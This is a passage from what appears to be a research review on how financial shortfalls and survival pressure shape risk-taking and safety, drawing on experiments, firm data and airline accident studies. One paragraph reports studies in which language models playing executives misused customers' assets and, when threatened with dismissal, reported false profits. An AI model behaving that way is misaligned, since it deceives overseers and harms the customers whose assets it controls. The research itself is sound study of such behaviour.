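Sitkin and Weingart studied how the choice to race is affected by two circumstances, how the problem was framed and how earlier risky decisions had turned out. They proposed that these circumstances act through two intermediate steps, risk propensity (a person's tendency to take risks) and risk perception (how risky the person thinks this particular decision is). Most researchers had looked for a direct effect of such circumstances on choice. According to UBC Sauder's *Business Risk Propensity Scale (BRPS)*, Sitkin and Weingart measured propensity with five questions, each on a ten-point scale, and measured perception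 separately.

The results supported the intermediate steps. People whose past risks had turned out well were more inclined to take risks, people more inclined to take risks saw less risk in racing, and people who saw less risk were more willing to race. A team that has made several dangerous decisions without harm may therefore make another because it looks safer, without having decided to accept more danger.

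This result may not apply directly to survival pressure. The team is short of money in every version of the exercise, so the study compares different framings and histories rather than poor teams and rich ones. "Risk" covers the sponsorship and the debt as well as the engine, so a person could rate the race as less risky without changing their estimate of the chance of engine failure. The study also measured risk propensity and perception with questionnaires, so some people may have called the race safe because they already wanted to enter it.

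### Shortfalls and the survival point

In *Motivation and Ability*, Ref, Hu and colleagues (2024) varied the financial position of an imaginary firm. Participants ran the firm, whose resources had fallen below its target, and decided what share of those resources to put into a risky option. The researchers expected this share to rise when resources were just below the target, level off as people began to think about survival, and rise again when the firm was close to failure. One of the researchers, Zur Shapira, had helped develop the model with two reference points.

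The first experiment, on management undergraduates, kept the target fixed and varied the shortfall. Firms with larger shortfalls therefore also had less money left, and either difference could have affected the choice. The supplement to *Motivation and Ability* describes three more experiments, all on people with management experience, that address this and other problems.

In the first of these, Experiment S1, the researchers randomly assigned 200 people to shortfalls of $15,000, $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000. Every firm had $300,000, and only the target varied, from $315,000 to $800,000. People put more into the risky option as the shortfall grew, and this trend accounted for about 13% of the variation in their choices (t(196) = 5.48, p < 0.001).

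Experiment S2 also varied the firm's money. Another 200 people ran firms that had either $180,000 or $900,000 and were either 10% or 50% below target. They put 24% into the risky option when the shortfall was small and 36% when it was large. Having five times as much money made no clear difference on average. It may have made people respond more strongly to the size of the shortfall, since the risky share rose from 22% to 37% in the richer firms but only from 26% to 34% in the poorer ones. The paper treats this difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.053 is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

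In Experiment S3, 289 people each made decisions for five firms, with shortfalls from $50,000 to $585,000. The researchers treated the largest shortfall as close to the survival point. The table compares neighboring shortfalls in S1 and S3. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the shortfall had no effect.

| Experiment | Increase in shortfall | Share in the risky option | p |
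|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | $15,000 to $100,000 | Rose | 0.051 |
| S1 | $100,000 to $300,000 | No clear change | 0.18 |
| S1 | $300,000 to $500,000 | Rose | 0.035 |
| S3 | $50,000 to $150,000 | Rose | < 0.001 |
| S3 | $150,000 to $300,000 | Rose | < 0.001 |
| S3 | $300,000 to $500,000 | No clear change | 0.17 |
| S3 | $500,000 to $585,000 | No clear change | 0.42 |

Both experiments support the claim that people take more risk as they fall further behind a target. The evidence for a renewed rise near the survival point is weaker. Ref and colleagues interpret the last rise in S1 as the effect of approaching that point, but every firm in S1 had $300,000, so a firm with a $500,000 shortfall was further from its target than one with a $15,000 shortfall but no closer to running out of money. In S3, where the last step was supposed to take firms close to closure, the average hardly changed.

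Although the average was flat, participants differed widely. After the experiment, the researchers grouped them by how their choices changed as the shortfall grew. Four common patterns together covered about three-quarters of the sample.

| Risk-taking before the firm neared closure | Share of sample | Raised it near closure | Lowered it near closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell throughout | 8% | 41% | 18% |
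| Rose throughout | 19% | 44% | 44% |
| Rose, then fell | 33% | 54% | 35% |
| Fell, then rose | 15% | 29% | 62% |

Across the four groups, roughly 45% of participants raised their risk-taking near closure and 41% lowered it. March and Shapira's model allows for both responses. Some of this split may be noise, because a person who has just made an unusually cautious choice will tend to make a bolder one next, whatever the firm's finances. The most common pattern, a rise and then a fall, appeared in only a third of the sample, so the average is an unreliable guide to a particular manager's choice.

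What people worry about seems to explain part of the difference. In S3, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about avoiding bad outcomes put 32% into the risky option, compared with 38% for the others, and their risk-taking rose less as the shortfall grew. In another experiment, the researchers used direct instructions to change how much participants worried about the firm's survival. They report that their experiments support the model, in which concern for survival reduces risk-taking.

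Ref and colleagues also distinguish wanting to take a risk from being able to. A participant can put half of a nearly bankrupt firm's money into a gamble, but a real firm in that position may not have enough money to enter a new market. They therefore expect actual risk-taking to be highest at moderate shortfalls, where firms both want to take risks and are able to.

That limit may not protect anyone from a safety risk, though, because a company without the money to expand can still easily skip a safety check.

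### Small stakes and absent victims

Experiments cannot bankrupt their participants and end quickly, while real managers may live with the threat of bankruptcy for months. It is unclear which way these differences bias the results. Real stakes could make people more careful than they are in the laboratory, but could also make them more desperate or give them stronger reasons to believe good news.

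The experiments also provide little evidence about harm to other people. In Ref and colleagues' tasks, the firm risks its own money. In the racing exercise, the drivers could die, but their lives come up only in passing, in the chief mechanic's argument for racing. Someone willing to risk a sponsorship might still refuse to risk harming patients. These studies are therefore good evidence that falling behind a target makes people more willing to take financial risks, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more willing to endanger others.

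Some recent experiments do include victims, but they use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in place of managers. Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025), in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, told models to act as the chief executive of a financial institution that could misuse customers' assets to repay its debts. Many chose to misuse the assets, and the models took more risks when governance structures were in place, according to Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance*. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, made four models the financial manager of a company and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The models reported accurately in the two profitable years in all 20 runs, but in 14 runs they reported a false profit in the third year of losses. A manager has no reason to invent a profit in a profitable year,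 so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the threat. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), by contrast, models that had to reallocate a company's resources were sometimes too cautious when the company was fragile. These results matter for firms that hand such decisions to AI, but they are poor evidence about human organizations. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that pairs of models moved toward each other's choices about as much as pairs of people did, but with little of the mutual adjustment that people showed. It also found that a simple persona description changed how much risk the models took.

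## Statistical studies of business risk-taking by firms in trouble

The companies in these experiments were imaginary, but other researchers have followed real ones, some of which went bankrupt. Much of their work stems from a puzzle that the management scholar Edward Bowman described in 1980. Investors usually demand a higher average return for accepting more risk, so riskier companies should earn more. But Bowman found that in most industries, companies with a higher average return on equity (yearly profit divided by the owners' equity) also had steadier returns. In 1982 he suggested that troubled companies take more risks, as prospect theory would predict.

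The same pattern can appear when no firm takes extra risks. Suppose two firms make identical decisions and each earns 10% a year for four years. In the fifth year, one earns 10% again, while the other loses 20% because a storm closes its factory. The unlucky firm's returns average 4%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, while the other firm's average 10%, with no variation.

Debt can also produce the pattern. A firm with $100 million of assets and no debt might earn $5 million in bad years and $15 million in good ones, a return on equity of 5% or 15%. If it had borrowed half the money at 6% interest, its return would be 4% or 24%. Its return on equity would vary twice as much, even though its business was no riskier. Later researchers therefore tested whether risk rises after a firm's performance falls, and some looked for better measures of risk.

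### Firms below their targets

In *Toward a Model of Risk in Declining Organizations*, Wiseman and Bromiley examined 344 poorly performing firms in 19 manufacturing industries. They measured risk as uncertainty in a firm's income and controlled for each firm's earlier risk. Income became more uncertain in firms that were shrinking and in firms with more debt relative to equity. Riskier firms then performed worse, so Wiseman and Bromiley described a trap in which decline leads firms to take unprofitable risks, which lead to further decline.

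Wiseman and Bromiley concluded that decline increases risk, but they also found that firms took less risk the further their expected performance fell short of their aspirations. Cyert and March's theory predicts that they would take more. This finding is probably why Audia and Greve count the study as evidence of caution.

Kent Miller and Wei-Ru Chen tested March and Shapira's model in 2004, using Altman's bankruptcy score to identify the firms closest to failure. Under the model, managers of such firms should become more careful as performance worsens if they focus on the survival point, but Miller and Chen found that risk rose.

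Audia and Greve found only six earlier studies in which performance below a target had affected risk-taking, and the six disagreed.

| Firms studied | Measure of risk-taking | As performance worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth by performance | Uncertainty of income or similar | Rose |
| Lowest tenth by bankruptcy score (Miller and Chen) | Uncertainty of income or similar | Rose |
| Sales down in at least four of seven years (Wiseman and Bromiley) | Uncertainty of income or similar | Fell |
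| All firms below target | Uncertainty of income or similar | Fell |
| Radio stations below target | Change of program format | Rose, but not for the riskiest changes |
| Hospitals below the industry average two years running | Organizational change | Rose |

Audia and Greve suspected that large and small firms respond differently to financial trouble, and that a study's result therefore depends on which kind it includes. They followed 11 publicly traded Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995, for a total of 178 yearly observations. The smallest had fewer than 600 employees and the largest, Mitsubishi, had about 78,000. Audia and Greve treated buying machinery and expanding factories as risky, because demand for ships fluctuates widely and a shipyard can't easily dispose of specialized equipment. Each firm's target was a weighted average of its past returns.

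Small shipbuilders became more cautious as their returns fell, while large ones became bolder or did not change. Audia and Greve estimated that a return on equity ten percentage points further below target was associated with about 7% less machinery at the smallest firm and about 31% more at the largest. The predicted response changed direction at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery and about 6,600 for factory expansion as a whole, so there is no single size at which a shipbuilder stops worrying about survival. Performance relative to other shipbuilders made no clear difference.

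This fits the idea that managers of small firms focus on the survival point. Expansion also strained the finances of small firms but not large ones, so the danger was real. But the study did not measure what managers focused on, and small firms may have found it harder to borrow. Audia and Greve controlled for each firm's operating cash flow, but that does not measure a bank's willingness to lend. They also had no accounts for 12 unlisted shipbuilders, two of which failed during the period.

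### Deadlines

A struggling firm often has a date by which it must succeed, such as the day its cash runs out or a funding round begins. *The Dynamics of the Performance–Risk Relationship Within a Performance Period* (Lehman, Hahn and colleagues, 2011) studied deadlines using data on American football, where the clock and the score are always visible. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it usually kicks, either far down the field or at the goal for three points. It can instead try to gain the remaining yards, but if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended.

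The researchers examined 22,603 fourth-down decisions from 1,520 National Football League games in the 2000 to 2005 seasons. Teams took the riskier option about 11% of the time, and it worked in 46% of those cases. They took it on 6% of fourth downs in the first quarter and 19% in the last.

A team's deficit affected its risk-taking much more near the end of the game. In the second quarter, scoring a seven-point touchdown when about 14 points behind made a team only 0.6 percentage points less likely to take the risk on its next fourth down. In the last quarter, the same touchdown made it about 25 percentage points less likely. At a deficit of 42 points, a touchdown instead made the team about 25 percentage points more likely to take the risk. Late in the game, teams were therefore most willing to gamble when they were around 28 points behind, and teams further behind played more conservatively.

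Lehman and colleagues think that teams far behind were protecting their reputations, which they treat as a form of survival. Another explanation is that a team 42 points behind with eight minutes left can't win, so a gamble has little to offer it. Such deficits were also rare. Teams that were level or behind in the last quarter trailed by about ten points on average, so the estimate for 42 points depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted. The increase at moderate deficits is more secure, but it need not reflect a greater taste for risk, because a team that is behind and short of time has good reason to keep the ball. (The researchers left out the last two minutes of each game, when trying for the yards may be the less risky choice.)

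The football results are evidence about deadlines rather than bankruptcy, because a team that loses badly still plays the following week. They suggest that a deadline increases risk-taking most when success is unlikely but still possible. If the pump maker has a month to convince its last potential investor, its managers are in much the same position as a team 14 points behind in the last quarter.

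### Whether firms in debt gamble

Finance researchers have tested the prediction that owners gain from gambles when their firm is deep in debt, but it is hard to tell which investments are gambles. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied the oil and gas industry because companies there must report exploratory wells, drilled to find new reserves, separately from development wells, drilled to extract oil or gas from proved reserves. In Gilje's sample of 184 US companies, 26% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of development wells.

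Exploration is unusually well suited to a gamble for resurrection. In a draft of the same paper, Gilje (2015) reported that companies found reserves worth ten times their exploration spending in 13% of yearly observations and failed to recover that spending in 27%. Drilling a well takes one to a few months, so a company close to default could hope for a discovery in time to save it.

Companies with more debt explored less. On average, companies put 32% of their capital spending into exploration and related land purchases. A one-standard-deviation increase in leverage lowered that share by 8.5%, to about 29%. When a company's leverage was in the top quarter of the sample, the share was 21.6% lower, or about 25%. Companies also reduced this share in the years before they filed for bankruptcy.

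This could have happened because companies that planned safer drilling found it easier to borrow. Gilje therefore used the falls in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which hurt some companies more than others because they owned different mixes of oil and gas. He compared companies that had similar debts before prices fell. The estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% in the hardest-hit group and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The harder-hit companies cut their risky share relative to the others.

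The cuts were largest at companies with bank loans, short-term debt or strict financial covenants. None of the loan contracts limited exploration, and Gilje concludes that the financial covenants gave banks indirect influence over drilling. A company that must soon ask its bank to renew a loan also has reason to look careful.

Gilje's review of earlier work includes two studies with similar results. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) examined 31 firms in financial distress and found no sign that they had made large or unusually risky investments or acquisitions. Joshua Rauh (2009) studied company pension funds, where the temptation to take risks should be strong because a US government insurer covers much of the shortfall if the company fails. He found that the funds took less investment risk as their companies' finances worsened.

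Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, used 40 years of data and reached the opposite conclusion. Firms normally postpone investment when the future is unusually uncertain, because waiting may show whether a project is worthwhile. Distressed firms invested more at such times, and their investments created less value. Risk-shifting would explain this, since greater uncertainty makes a large gain more likely. But Eisdorfer measured how much firms invested, while Gilje observed which projects they chose. A distressed firm could invest more in uncertain times and still prefer the safer projects available.

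The studies may disagree partly because their firms differed in how close they were to failure and who controlled them. Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2019), in *In the Path of the Storm*, studied US industrial firms struck by hurricanes. Moderately distressed firms moved into riskier and less valuable lines of business. Highly distressed firms did not, because they had breached covenants and their creditors stopped them. Shareholder supervision also seems to matter. According to *Strategic Risk Shifting and the Idiosyncratic Volatility Puzzle*, distressed firms took on more firm-specific risk when large institutional investors monitored them less closely.

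Gilje's evidence on what firms do as bankruptcy approaches deserves more weight than Miller and Chen's. He observed managers' choices, and the price falls give some assurance that financial trouble came before the change in drilling. The uncertain income in Miller and Chen's study may be a symptom of the trouble itself. However, Gilje's results come from one industry in which banks had considerable influence, and a young company that relies on investors may have no lender to restrain it.

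### Average effects across studies

*Unfinished business* (2023), the largest meta-analysis of how firms respond to performance above and below their targets, combines 516 effects from 205 studies. The average correlation between performance below target and a firm's response was −0.076, meaning that firms responded more strongly as performance fell. This accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in their responses, so a firm's shortfall alone is a very poor predictor of what it will do. Above the target there was no significant average effect, because some studies found stronger responses and others weaker ones.

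The averages also hide large differences between settings. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback*, which pools 263 effects from 156 studies, found averages from −0.106 to 0.055 depending on the context and the kind of response, so even the direction of the effect sometimes changed. The effect varied with the firm's age, its form of ownership and the stability of its market. *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, a review of 113 studies, likewise argues that conflicting results often come from studying different actions under different conditions.

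One of those conditions may be the chief executive's experience. In *Unfinished business*, the average correlation below target was −0.059 in studies that took account of a chief executive's time in the job or career experience, and −0.110 in studies that did not. *Unfinished business* attributes the difference to long experience making executives overconfident and slower to react to bad results. This is weak evidence because it compares two groups of studies, which may differ in many other ways, rather than experienced and inexperienced executives.

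These averages have two more serious limits as evidence about survival pressure. The "responses" include risk-taking but also research spending, strategic change and the search for new ideas, some of which may make a firm safer. And most firms that miss a target are in no danger of closing, so the few that are may react quite differently from the average.

No comparable average of study results exists for threat rigidity. In their review of the research since 1981, DeBode and Mazzei conclude that the theory is popular but has developed little, and that researchers have often departed from its assumptions and core arguments. They call for studies that follow rigidity over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. A shipbuilder's caution is weak evidence for threat rigidity because it has more than one possible explanation. Its managers may have cut investment because they had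 less information and fell back on habit, as the theory predicts, or because they understood their position and wanted to save cash.

### Financial risk and danger to others

The usual measures of risk-taking are poor even for financial risk. Gilje found that swings in a company's profits and share price correlated only weakly with the proportion of its money it put into risky drilling. Competition, regulation and turbulent markets can make income less steady without any decision by managers. Hahn and Lehman (2022), in *Towards a Multi-Dimensional Perspective of Performance Feedback and Risk Taking*, show that the definition of risk-taking also matters. Some researchers define it as the tendency to take a gamble and others as the amount staked. In simulations, these and other differences in definition led to inconsistent results for firms' long-term performance and survival.

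The larger problem is that financial risk can fall while physical danger rises, as with the pump maker's smaller test. A dry exploratory well costs the company's owners and lenders money but need not hurt anyone. A development well in a proven field is a safe investment, but a worn valve that the company has put off replacing can still injure the crew. Gilje's measure would count a move from exploration to development as a reduction in risk, even if the company also delayed such repairs.

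Creditors who limit a firm's financial risks may still fail to protect safety, unless they expect an accident to threaten repayment. A lender can see a company spending money on an exploratory well, but skipping an inspection saves cash and can even help the company comply with a covenant that sets a minimum cash balance. At the pump maker, the bank might veto an expensive new product and never hear about a shortened alarm test.

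The probabilities of failure also differ. More than half of the risky fourth-down plays and a quarter of the exploratory wells failed, whereas the chance of a serious accident may be one in many thousands. People weigh rare losses differently from common ones, so a firm's willingness to gamble on a well is poor evidence that it would risk a disaster.

One finance study comes closer to the pump maker's main problem, which is timing. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) used detailed project data from 69 oil and gas firms. Heavily indebted firms completed projects early and accepted lower long-run returns, particularly when they were about to renegotiate their debts. They probably did so because finished projects made better collateral. Together with Gilje's earlier results, this suggests that debt can lead a company both to choose safer investments and to hurry them. A pump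 maker under the same pressure might please its bank by abandoning a speculative new device, but also launch the existing pump before its engineers had repeated the alarm test.

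## Airline finances and accident rates

Researchers can study both the finances and the accidents of US airlines, whereas records of drilling and factory building show only what firms did with their money. Even privately held US airlines must disclose their financial results, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) logs their accidents. US airlines also share a safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a difference between two of them is unlikely to come from different rules.

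The NTSB counts an event as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Lesser hazards, such as near misses, count as incidents. Airlines can hardly hide an accident, but they have some discretion over reporting incidents, and a careful airline may report more of them. Researchers therefore usually measure safety by accidents and use incidents as a check.

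### Profits and later accidents

In 1986 the economist Devra Golbe found no significant link between profits and safety at US airlines from 1952 to 1972, as Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, recount. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, argued that the early studies had too little data to detect one, and followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose's model, slightly simplified, is

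expected accidents = D × exp(b0 + b1 × M + other terms)

D is the airline's number of departures in a year, and M is its operating margin the year before. The other terms control for its average flight length, its experience, its share of international flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska, and changes that affected all airlines in the same year, such as better technology. The actual number of accidents varies around this expectation according to a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events.

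Rose estimated b1 at −0.97, which means that a margin one percentage point higher goes with about 1% fewer accidents the next year. The standard error was 0.54, so the estimate falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average. Some managers may be good at both making money and preventing accidents, which could explain why profitable airlines are safer than unprofitable ones, but doesn't easily explain why the same airline has more accidents after a year of low profits.

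The link also seemed to depend on the airline's size. The table gives the estimated change in accidents and incidents when an airline's margin in the previous year was one percentage point higher. Both columns compare each airline with itself over time.

| Airline size (departures a year) | Accidents, 1957–86 | Incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 75,000) | −2.7% | −4.1% |
| Medium (75,000 to 225,000) | −1.8% | −2.7% |
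| Large (over 225,000) | −0.7% (not significant) | +0.7% |

The accident data are too sparse to establish that the three groups differ, but the incident data show a clear difference. Large airlines may find it easier to raise money in a bad year, or the FAA may leave them less freedom to cut back. The "small" airlines are small only relative to others in the sample, because Rose left out commuter airlines and most regional ones.

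### The effect in absolute terms

In Rose's estimates, an increase of one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) in the margin lowered the expected accident rate by 7.4%. At the average rate for 1981 to 1986, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer in four million. An airline with 75,000 departures a year would therefore avoid about one accident every 53 years. About one accident in eight in Rose's sample was fatal. If profits affected fatal and other accidents equally, the airline would avoid one fatal accident in more than 400 years.

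The same difference looks larger to a regulator. US airlines made over five million flights a year in the mid-1980s, so a 7.4% lower accident rate across the industry would have meant at least one fewer accident a year.

A failing airline may suffer a much bigger change. If a small airline's margin drops from 5% to −15%, Rose's estimate for small airlines implies that its expected accident rate rises by a factor of exp(2.777 × 0.20), or about 1.74. Starting from 3.42 accidents per million departures, the rate would reach about 6.0. At 75,000 departures a year, the airline would go from one accident in 3.9 years to one in 2.2 years. These figures are rough because they apply the estimate to a far larger swing than usual and start from the average rate for all airlines. Even at the higher rate, about 999,994 of every million flights would be free of accidents.

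### Measures closer to failure

An operating margin leaves out debt and cash, so it doesn't show how close an airline is to failing. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, studied debt at Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987. In their theory, more debt relative to equity could make an airline safer or more dangerous, depending on whether its effect on investment outweighs moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when others bear part of the loss. They found that the investment effect was stronger at airlines in good financial condition and moral hazard was stronger at those in difficulty, as the theory of risk-shifting predicts.

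Noronha and Singal used bond ratings to measure financial health in *Financial health and airline safety* (2004). Among US airlines from 1983 to 1998, those with better ratings had fewer mishaps, according to Pérez-Granja and colleagues. A bond rating is closer to a forecast of survival than a profit margin is, but ratings change slowly and some airlines have none. In *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (2005), Raghavan and Rhoades returned to profits, using US data from 1955 to 2002, and again found more accidents at less profitable airlines, especially small regional ones.

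Altman's bankruptcy score has been a worse predictor of accidents. Wang, Hofer and Dresner (2013) applied it to US airlines from 1991 to 2008 and found no direct link between the score and accidents. They also modeled an indirect effect, in which finances affect safety spending and spending affects accidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues report that airlines that spent more on safety had fewer accidents, and that accidents led airlines to spend more.

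The international studies found similar results. *Financial performance and safety in the aviation industry* (Fardnia, Kaspereit and colleagues, 2020) examined 110 airlines in 26 countries from 1990 to 2009. More profitable airlines and those that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. Debt and liquidity (the ability to pay bills when due) also seemed to matter, but not in every version of the model.

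Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker (2025), in *Flying safe*, extended this work to 372 airlines in 70 countries from 1990 to 2016. In a model with financial and country variables, a net profit margin 7.8 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with about 10% fewer accidents the next year, close to Rose's result. The bankruptcy score had no significant effect. Adding the characteristics of boards and chief executives to the model shrank the estimated effect of profit by about 90%, and it was no longer significant. Airlines whose directors had fewer qualifications or sat on many other boards had more accidents. However, board data were available for only 107 airlines, so adding those variables cut the sample from 2,350 yearly observations to 489. The smaller sample may itself have hidden the effect of profit, so these results do not establish that bad governance causes both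 the losses and the accidents.

Another weakness of *Flying safe* is that it used revenue to estimate how much each airline flew, because its data did not include departures. A fare war reduces revenue and margins but not the number of flights. An airline in a fare war would therefore seem to have a higher accident rate than it really had just when its profits were low, which could explain part of the link between low profits and accidents.

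These studies provide stronger evidence linking accidents to low profits than to approaching bankruptcy. This may be partly because bankruptcy scores raise so many false alarms for airlines, and an error-prone measure tends to make a real effect look smaller. Khadivar and colleagues also included profit and liquidity in the same model as the bankruptcy score, which left the score little to explain because both are components of it. But Rose also found a result that was difficult to interpret. At small airlines with the same margin, better interest coverage or more working capital was associated with more reported incidents.

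### Accidents near the profit target

In a 2013 study, Peter Madsen, a management scholar at Brigham Young University (BYU), examined 915 accidents at 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. An airline's accident risk was highest when its profitability was close to its target, and fell by 7% for every 10% that profitability moved away from the target in either direction. Risk therefore did not simply rise as finances worsened. BYU News reports that Madsen found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis on 5,829 incidents. That is a useful check because 915 accidents is only about seven per airline, which is few for estimating separate slopes above and below the target.

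The difference is again small in absolute terms. Madsen cited an estimate that someone who flew every day would fly for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash. With a 7% higher risk, the figure would still be more than 32,000 years, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*.

Madsen's explanation draws on Cyert and March's theory. Suppose an airline has a profit target of $100 million and could save $3 million by shortening training. If it expects to earn $98 million, the saving would carry it past the target. If it expects $60 million, the saving wouldn't be enough, and if it expects $140 million, it doesn't need the money. Madsen doubts that managers make this calculation consciously, but people close to a goal tend to take more risks to reach it, even if they don't notice.

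The football teams behaved similarly, gambling most when they were behind but could still catch up. The explanation also suggests why earlier studies disagreed. If accident risk peaks at the target, a straight line fitted to airlines mostly above their targets will show accidents falling as profits rise, while one fitted to airlines mostly below will show accidents rising with profits. But this doesn't explain why the link Rose found between profits and safety was strongest at small airlines.

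(Pérez-Granja and colleagues summarize Madsen's result differently, as more accidents below the target and fewer above it. Madsen's own description to BYU News, and the summaries by Khadivar and by Stamolampros, all have the peak at the target.)

If managers save money on safety when they are near a target, their maintenance spending should fall at that point. But Madsen's model already included maintenance, so lower maintenance spending probably can't account for the whole peak. Tighter schedules, shorter training or hurried inspections might account for it.

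Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve provide evidence about airlines below the target. They studied what airlines around the world did after an accident that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% and those with high profits by 29%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Among airlines with below-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Gaba and Greve believe managers of weak airlines replaced suspect aircraft because they feared their companies would not survive another accident or a scandal.

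This supports the idea that poor performance can make managers more careful, as March and Shapira's model predicts for managers who focus on the survival point. It is weaker evidence that poor performance prevents accidents. A struggling airline may also sell aircraft to raise cash. Top managers make fleet decisions in view of the press, while savings on training or maintenance happen lower in the company and attract less notice. Gaba and Greve suggest that top managers may replace aircraft to compensate for cost-cutting they suspect elsewhere in the company.

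An airline far below its target may have other reasons for a good safety record. It may have grounded its oldest aircraft, which would lower its accident rate even if nobody became more careful. Failing airlines also often merge rather than liquidate. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, noted that accidents would make such an airline worth less to a buyer, which gives its owners a reason to keep it safe.

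An airline's profit target is different from the point at which it would fail. BYU News describes the safest airlines as those doing much better or much worse than in their recent past, so the target seems to depend on an airline's own record. An airline that loses 5% of its revenue every year would then be close to its target even as it ran out of cash. Another that earned 12% last year and 4% this year would be well below its target but in no danger of failing. Madsen's result is therefore good evidence about how a target within reach affects safety, but little evidence about airlines that are about to fail.

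### Fuel prices and other outside pressures

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, looked at pressures that affect the whole US industry at once, such as the world price of fuel. An airline's accident can damage its own profits, but it can't raise fuel prices. Stamolampros compared the number of accidents and serious incidents in each month from June 1990 to December 2014 (1,628 in total) with economic conditions up to three months earlier.

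A 10% increase in the price of jet fuel was followed three months later by 8% to 9% more accidents and incidents. The median month had five across the industry, so the increase amounts to roughly one more every two months. Higher interest rates and a more volatile stock market were also associated with more accidents, while industrial production had no clear association with them. The fuel result is less secure because it was statistically significant only with a delay of exactly three months.

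Economic trouble might cause accidents by changing managers' decisions or by putting employees under stress. Stamolampros measured managers' decisions by the number of workplace safety violations that government inspectors found per inspection, and employee stress by the satisfaction expressed in 2,718 airline employees' reviews on the website Glassdoor. Violations rose after increases in fuel prices and interest rates. They also predicted accidents, while employee satisfaction did not. Stamolampros concluded that managers' decisions were the more likely cause.

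That conclusion needs caution. The satisfaction data cover only 80 months, compared with 286 for the violations data, so the satisfaction test was much less likely to detect an effect of financial stress. The method is also valid only if fuel prices and interest rates affect accidents solely through the decisions that violations measure. If expensive fuel also leads airlines to carry smaller reserves or change their routes, the estimate includes those effects.

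A fuel shock hits rich airlines as well as poor ones, so industry-wide financial pressure is not the same as a threat to an airline's survival. Rose's 1987 paper found no effect of average profits on accidents in yearly data for the whole industry from 1955 onward. Yearly averages could easily hide an effect that takes three months, and good years at some airlines may cancel out bad years at others.

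### Reverse causation

An airline may lose money in a given year because it had an accident, rather than the reverse. Suppose an airline would have earned a margin of 5%, but a crash costs it 6% of its revenue in repairs, claims and lost bookings. It then reports a loss for the same year as the crash. If this happened to enough airlines, a comparison of profits and accidents within each year would show that unprofitable airlines crash more, even if money had no effect on safety.

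Rose and most later researchers therefore compared accidents with the previous year's or quarter's finances. This does not entirely eliminate the problem, although Pérez-Granja and colleagues write that it does. An airline with bad procedures may crash one year, lose money because of it, and crash again the next year because of the same procedures. The loss would come before the second crash without causing it. In Rose's data the bias is probably small, because an unexpectedly high number of accidents in one year was only weakly related to the number in the next (a coefficient of 0.076).

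Shareholders also seem to lose little from a typical accident. Stamolampros cites studies in which airlines lost about 1% of their market value after a crash, or about 2.5% when they appeared to be at fault. A small airline with little cash could lose far more.

A delay between safety cuts and accidents could also hide a real effect. An airline can raise this year's profit by cutting its safety spending, and any resulting accidents may come later, so the data would show a profitable year before the accidents. Noronha and Singal gave this as a possible reason for the mixed results of earlier studies, according to Khadivar and colleagues.

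### Rare events

At the average rate in Rose's data, an airline with 75,000 departures a year can expect 0.26 accidents annually and will have none in about 77% of years. If its margin improves by one standard deviation, that share rises to about 79%. A manager could hardly detect the difference from the airline's own record over a career.

Pooling airlines makes an effect easier to detect, but a researcher would still need roughly 5,300 accidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.4% difference in accident rates between two equally large groups of flights. Rose's whole sample had about 980, although using the full range of profits instead of two groups made the estimate somewhat more precise. When Rose split the data into ten-year periods before and after the US government deregulated the industry in 1978, the standard errors doubled and the link between profits and accidents was no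 longer clear. Golbe's failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

The choice of statistical model can also matter because so many of the accident counts are zero. A Poisson model assumes that counts vary about as much as their average, and Pérez-Granja and colleagues argue that airline accident counts vary more than this and include too many zeros. They fitted a two-part model to quarterly US data from 1991 to 2018, predicting whether an airline has any accidents and, separately, how many. More profitable airlines were less likely to have an accident, but among airlines that had at least one, the more profitable had a higher expected number. The second finding is hard to interpret and probably depends on few cases, since an airline seldom has several accidents in three months. Rose, and separately Khadivar and colleagues, tested the Poisson assumption on their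 own data and found no reason to reject it.

### Fleets, routes and regulation

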